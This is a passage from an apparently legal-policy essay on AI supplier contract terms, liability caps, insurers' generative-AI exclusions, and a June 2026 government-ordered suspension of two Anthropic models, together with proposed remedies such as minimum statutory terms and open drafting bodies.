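Shelkey, a partner at the law firm Morgan Lewis, also gives the best evidence that buyers are still pushing for stronger terms. Sophisticated customers now ask for performance warranties, audit rights and liability that depends on results. More deals include accuracy thresholds and a duty to fix the system when it misses them. Vendors resist some of these demands, and Shelkey sees the balance shifting toward buyers only slowly, in deals where AI performs critical tasks.

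Advice to buyers has become more demanding too. National Law Review's *Updating the Boilerplate and Post-Signature Governance* (2026) recommends a right to run red-team tests, notice of safety incidents, and a procedure for revising the contract whenever the model changes substantially. It also suggests "supercaps", higher limits on liability for particular kinds of harm.

But Shelkey's clients negotiate complex deals, unlike a small integrator buying through a web page. Individual bargaining may help preserve the weak text, because the customers most able to force a change get private exceptions and lose interest in the public terms. That leaves the smallest firms to complain about them.

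### Custom as evidence of care

In March 1928 two tugs, the *Montrose* and the *Hooper*, were towing coal barges from Virginia to New York when a gale blew up off New Jersey. Each tug lost a barge. Four other tows had taken shelter after hearing a mildly worrying morning forecast, and the evening forecast was worse. The tugs' masters missed it because their own radios were broken and the owner had not supplied any. Only one company on that coast equipped its tugs with radios.

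In *The TJ Hooper* (1932), Judge Learned Hand held the tugs liable anyway. He accepted that common practice in an industry is usually a good guide to reasonable care, but wrote that "a whole calling may have unduly lagged" in adopting a new device, and that the courts have the last word. A good radio receiver was cheap and fairly reliable, and it was the only way to learn of some dangers.

A developer that fails to warn of a fault therefore cannot fully defend itself by showing that its rivals promise no warnings either. Later courts have applied Hand's rule outside shipping. In *Helling v. Carey* (1974), the Washington Supreme Court found eye doctors negligent for not giving a simple glaucoma test to a patient under 40, although their profession did not routinely test people that young. Other courts have read Hand more narrowly. A federal court in Ohio wrote in 1972 that judges override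 custom only when later technology shows the custom to be negligent.

Warning customers about a known fault looks a lot like carrying a radio, since an email costs almost nothing, but the comparison is harder to make for paying six evaluators for four months.

Hand's decision was also easier because some tugs had radios, so the court could say that their owners were right and the others too slack. If one large developer promised to report faults within 72 hours, an injured patient's lawyer could point to it. If every developer used the same clause without that promise, a court could still find the whole industry careless, but that would be a bigger step with no working example of anything better. So a few better contracts can serve as evidence long before their terms become standard, and that evidence is lost if everyone uses the same weak form.

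The architects' forms raise a different problem, because Hand's rule concerns how careful a firm must be once it owes somebody a duty. In Louisiana, an architect escaped liability to an injured worker because its contract gave it no responsibility for site safety. A developer might similarly argue that its terms make the customer responsible for checking outputs. The comparison is imperfect, since a developer makes the product that caused the harm, while an architect only visits the site. But a standard form probably protects a firm better by removing a duty than by setting a low standard of care.

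### Insurers leave instead of endorsing

Insurers have mostly not accepted the suppliers' terms as a sign of safety, and many have started refusing to cover the risk. A commercial general liability policy covers a business for injuries and property damage it causes, and for some other wrongs such as libel. Insurers widely use forms from the Insurance Services Office (ISO), part of the data company Verisk, and Insurance News' *Industry moves to carve out silent AI risks* describes them as industry standards. In January 2026 ISO introduced three optional exclusions for generative AI.

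| Form | Cover that the insurer removes |
|---|---|
| CG 40 47 | Injury, property damage, and "personal and advertising injury" such as libel |
| CG 40 48 | Personal and advertising injury only |
| CG 35 08 | Injury and property damage under a separate policy for products and completed work |

The exclusion applies to harm "arising out of" generative AI. The Insurance Services Office's *Exclusion* (2025) defines generative AI as a system trained on data "with the ability to create content or responses". The definition depends on what the system can do, so the triage tool's model would count even if the harmful output was only a number. It is less clear whether an injury arises out of AI when a nurse reads the score, agrees with it and makes the decision. American courts tend to read "arising out of" broadly but exclusions narrowly, and Lyons (2026), in *Arising Out of AI?*, expects disputes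 over coverage.

Some insurers go further. *Verisk to Roll Out New General Liability Exclusions for Generative AI Exposures*, by Big I, an American association of insurance agents, quotes a Berkley exclusion that applies to the use of AI "by any person or entity". Under a literal reading, a hospital could lose cover because a supplier used AI without telling it.

The exclusion has spread quickly, but more slowly than one forecast. A co-founder of Testudo, a company that sells replacement cover, expected 95 per cent of insurers to adopt it immediately. Rosanes (2026), in *The AI clause that may already be on your contractor client's policy*, reported 2,369 exclusion records in force in August and no replacement product from a state-licensed ("admitted") insurer. In September, most insurers' policies still did not mention AI, according to Rosanes (2026), in *Think-tank warns brokers against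 assuming AI is covered*. By November the exclusions were also appearing in professional liability policies, and Lucas (2026), in *Why your clients probably aren’t covered for AI*, warned brokers that most clients had not checked.

Losing insurance cover could push buyers to demand safer terms. Construction clients, for example, often require contractors to carry specified insurance. Gallagher's *What construction companies should know*, a broker's guide, warns that the exclusion can put a contractor in breach of that requirement or damage its bid. That gives the contractor a reason to ask its software supplier for an indemnity.

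The triage company has the same reason but no bargaining power. In the earlier example, a patient wins $2 million from it. Ordinary insurance would pay the patient, but with the exclusion the company must find the money itself, and it can recover at most $60,000 from the developer under the liability cap. If the company has $500,000 in assets, the patient receives up to $560,000, and at least $1.44 million remains unpaid unless the hospital is also at fault.

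Specialist insurance may not fill this gap. Testudo planned to cover injuries caused by AI outputs, but only for businesses that use other firms' systems. It declined to cover developers, software vendors, and companies that customise a model to build their own product. The hospital could therefore buy the cover, but the triage company probably could not. Testudo reasoned that such firms already had professional cover for technology errors, but the exclusions have since been extended to that kind of policy.

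An insurer could charge less to customers that evaluate their AI systems and report faults promptly. Testudo instead promised a policy without "invasive, time-consuming audits", which will please customers but gives the insurer less information about which of them are careful. So far, insurers' AI exclusions seem to have done more to leave small integrators' losses uncovered than to improve anyone's contract. John Doyle, chief executive of the insurance broker Marsh, has called for a more nuanced approach and said that a broad exclusion could cause "real confusion and uncertainty" (Saini, 2026, *Broad AI Exclusions in Insurance Policies Could Create Uncertainty, Marsh CEO Says*).

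### One clause, every customer

Common terms can also fail everywhere at once. Suppose 400 hospitals each have a 1 per cent chance of losing their triage tool in a given week. If the failures are independent, about four hospitals lose it each week, and twenty would almost never lose it in the same week. If all 400 depend on one model and one suspension clause, the average is still four, but in one week out of a hundred every hospital loses the tool, and neighbouring hospitals cannot help each other.

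Something close to this happened in June 2026. Anthropic released two models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, on 9 June. On 12 June, the US government ordered it to bar foreign nationals from both (Anthropic, *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*, 2026). The government was concerned about a way of bypassing Fable's safeguards. Anthropic could not check users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone. The controls ended on 30 June, and access returned on 1 July, after 19 days (Anthropic, *Redeploying Fable 5*, 2026). This was the first use of export controls to restrict access to an AI model (Lawfare, June 2026).

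| | Business terms | Consumer terms | June 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Notice | "Reasonable efforts" at written notice, with no minimum period | Anthropic may suspend without notice, though it tries to warn | The models went off on the day of the order |
| Substitute | No promise | No promise that any feature will stay available | Anthropic's other models kept working |
| Refund | The suspension clause offers none | None, unless the terms or the law provide for one | Anthropic reportedly offered some subscribers partial refunds |
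| Compensation | None for a suspension | None for a suspension | No contractual right to any |

ConductAtlas captured the business suspension clause on 11 May, a month before the order, so Anthropic did not write the clause in response to it. The refunds came from outside the contract. Anthropic's *Consumer Terms of Service* (2025) make payments non-refundable in most cases, but Tech Jack Solutions' *AI Models News* (2026), relaying a Forbes report, says subscribers who upgraded between 9 and 14 June could get a partial refund if they cancelled by 20 June.

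Anthropic may suspend a customer when it reasonably believes that the law forbids it to serve that customer. The order restricted only foreign nationals, so an American business whose staff were all American citizens might have argued that Anthropic had no right to suspend it. Anthropic could have answered that it had no way to tell American citizens from foreign nationals. Winning the argument would have been worth little, since Anthropic's liability cap also excludes the cost of buying a substitute service.

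Integrators were more exposed than Anthropic, because their own contracts may not mention government orders. According to Terms.Law, a lawyer's site about contracts, software contracts usually cover the vendor's failures and natural disasters. The hospital would say that the triage company had broken its promise to keep the tool running. The company would rely on its *force majeure* clause, which excuses events beyond a party's control, and the hospital would reply that the clause lists earthquakes and wars but not government orders. The developer's contract clearly protects the developer in this case, so the triage company could be left paying for an interruption that it neither caused nor could have prevented.

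The suspension was a mild test because the models had been out for only three days, so few products can have depended on them, and customers could move to an older Anthropic model. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) highlights integrations that adopt the newest model automatically, and advises firms to check whether a switch requires fresh validation, as it would for a triage tool. The same order against a model that thousands of products had used for a year would do far more damage. Steptoe's *The AI in Your Practice Can Vanish by Government Order* concludes that nothing critical should depend on one model.

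The suspension clause settled who would bear the cost of the shutdown in the same way for every business on the standard terms, though it didn't cause the shutdown. In Lehman's case a common clause let thousands of counterparties end their contracts on the same day, whereas here a single supplier controlled access. A contract can't oblige a developer to break the law, but it could require notice within hours, a refund for the lost period, and continued access to the previous model where the law allows. The triage company could promise the hospital a backup model that it has already tested.

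### Is a mediocre common term better than none?

Defenders of common terms can accept most of this and still prefer a weak clause to a missing one. Suppose 100 suppliers and 1,000 buyers have 10,000 contracts, all requiring notice of faults within 30 days, which is too slow for a hospital. If the contracts share a text, a protocol that each party signs once could cut the deadline to 72 hours with at most 1,100 signatures. If every contract were different, lawyers would have to renegotiate all 10,000, and many would have no notice clause to amend. The stay protocols, which changed banks' existing derivatives contracts after 2014, show that this approach can work.

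The argument is sound where the weakness is a number, such as a deadline, but weaker where the clause's structure is wrong. If each firm has to tell only its own customer, a notice takes nine days to pass through three firms to the hospital, and with a shorter deadline it would still have to pass through each firm in turn. A common term can also make legislators think that somebody has dealt with the problem, though that effect is hard to measure.

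Making a common term easy to amend helps only if whoever can amend it has a reason to improve it. Anthropic can already change its terms for every business customer, while its customers can't change them at all. With the pari passu clause, nobody was in charge of the text for years. A mediocre common term is therefore better than none when an identifiable body maintains it, buyers have some say in that body, and any supplier remains free to promise more. If suppliers couldn't promise more, a court would have no example of better practice to point to, as the court in The T.J. Hooper had with the tugs that carried radios.

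### What it would take to keep terms open to change

| Remedy | What it needs | How it could fail |
|---|---|---|
| Minimum terms in law | A duty that a legislature can define, and somebody to enforce it | Suppliers treat the minimum as the most they need to offer |
| Drafting bodies with buyers and patients | Votes for them, and money for their lawyers | The largest firms still do the drafting |
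| Fixed review dates | A permanent body, and a penalty for missing the date | The body renews the text without reading it |
| Amendment by protocol | A shared text and a public list of signatories | Firms that would lose by the change refuse to sign |
| A request from regulators | Power over the firms, and a body that can change the text | Regulators ask for different things |

Insurance has long had minimum terms. New York's legislature prescribed a standard fire policy in the nineteenth century, and other states copied it. Insurers could offer more cover than the statute required, but not less. A legislature could also set minimum terms for AI, for example by requiring fault notices for medical tools and leaving suppliers to compete on speed. It could similarly limit how far insurers may exclude AI from cover that businesses must carry by law.

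Who belongs to the drafting body matters from the start. After the June order, Anthropic began working with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners to draft a common scale for the severity of "jailbreaks", tricks that get past a model's safeguards. The scale's four criteria measure how much an attacker gains and how easily. None measures the harm to customers when a developer or government responds by switching the model off, though hospitals might have asked for one that did. Anthropic has invited other industry partners and model providers to join, but integrators and patients would probably need funding to take part.

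The AIA's ten-year review cycle is too slow for AI. A yearly review would be better, with an extra one after any major change in the technology. The text could also set a stricter term that takes effect if the body misses a review date. If the notice period fell automatically from 72 hours to 48, for example, suppliers would have a reason to take part in the review.

Regulators persuaded ISDA to act partly because they supervised the banks that would sign. The American government also has power over AI developers, since it got two models taken off the market within hours with one letter. The Center for American Progress calls the administration's framework for advanced models "voluntary" in name only, but Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration’s New De Facto AI*, notes that the administration had not published it. Buyers can't base a contract term on requirements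 they can't read, so a regulator who wanted better terms would have to ask for them in public, as the four financial regulators did in 2013.

Competition law limits what suppliers can agree among themselves. The European Commission's guidelines on cooperation between competitors, revised in 2023, treat standard terms as generally harmless if competitors can help write them, nobody has to use them and anyone can obtain them. The Commission looks more closely at terms that define the product itself or affect prices. The 2011 edition included an example of acceptable cooperation in which a consumer association helped insurers draft home insurance terms.

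An optional AI clause drafted through an open process should therefore be legally safe. Developers would not be protected if they agreed that none of them would offer evaluation access, or if they jointly decided how much to charge for it. De facto governance needs nearly everyone to use the same rule, but a trade body that forces its members to use a text gives up much of its legal protection. Setting a minimum that members may exceed reduces this problem. The guidelines do not cover terms that one company writes alone, but EU law separately forbids dominant companies from imposing unfair trading conditions.

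Unfair-terms law can remove a bad clause without anyone's agreement, but it mostly protects consumers. The EU's 1993 directive on unfair terms does not protect a hospital or a software company. British law does let a business challenge an unreasonable limit on liability in the other side's standard terms. But Anthropic's business terms put British customers under Irish law, so those customers might not be able to rely on the British rule.

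In 2023 the European Parliament proposed that unfair terms about components or services for high-risk AI systems should not bind small firms or startups on which another company had imposed them. This would have given the triage company a way to challenge the developer's terms, but the final AI Act left the rule out. The EU's Data Act has a similar rule that protects businesses of any size, and it treats as unfair any imposed term that excludes liability for gross negligence. But it applies only to terms about access to data and its use, so it probably does not cover a cap on liability for a model that underrates the urgency of chest pain.
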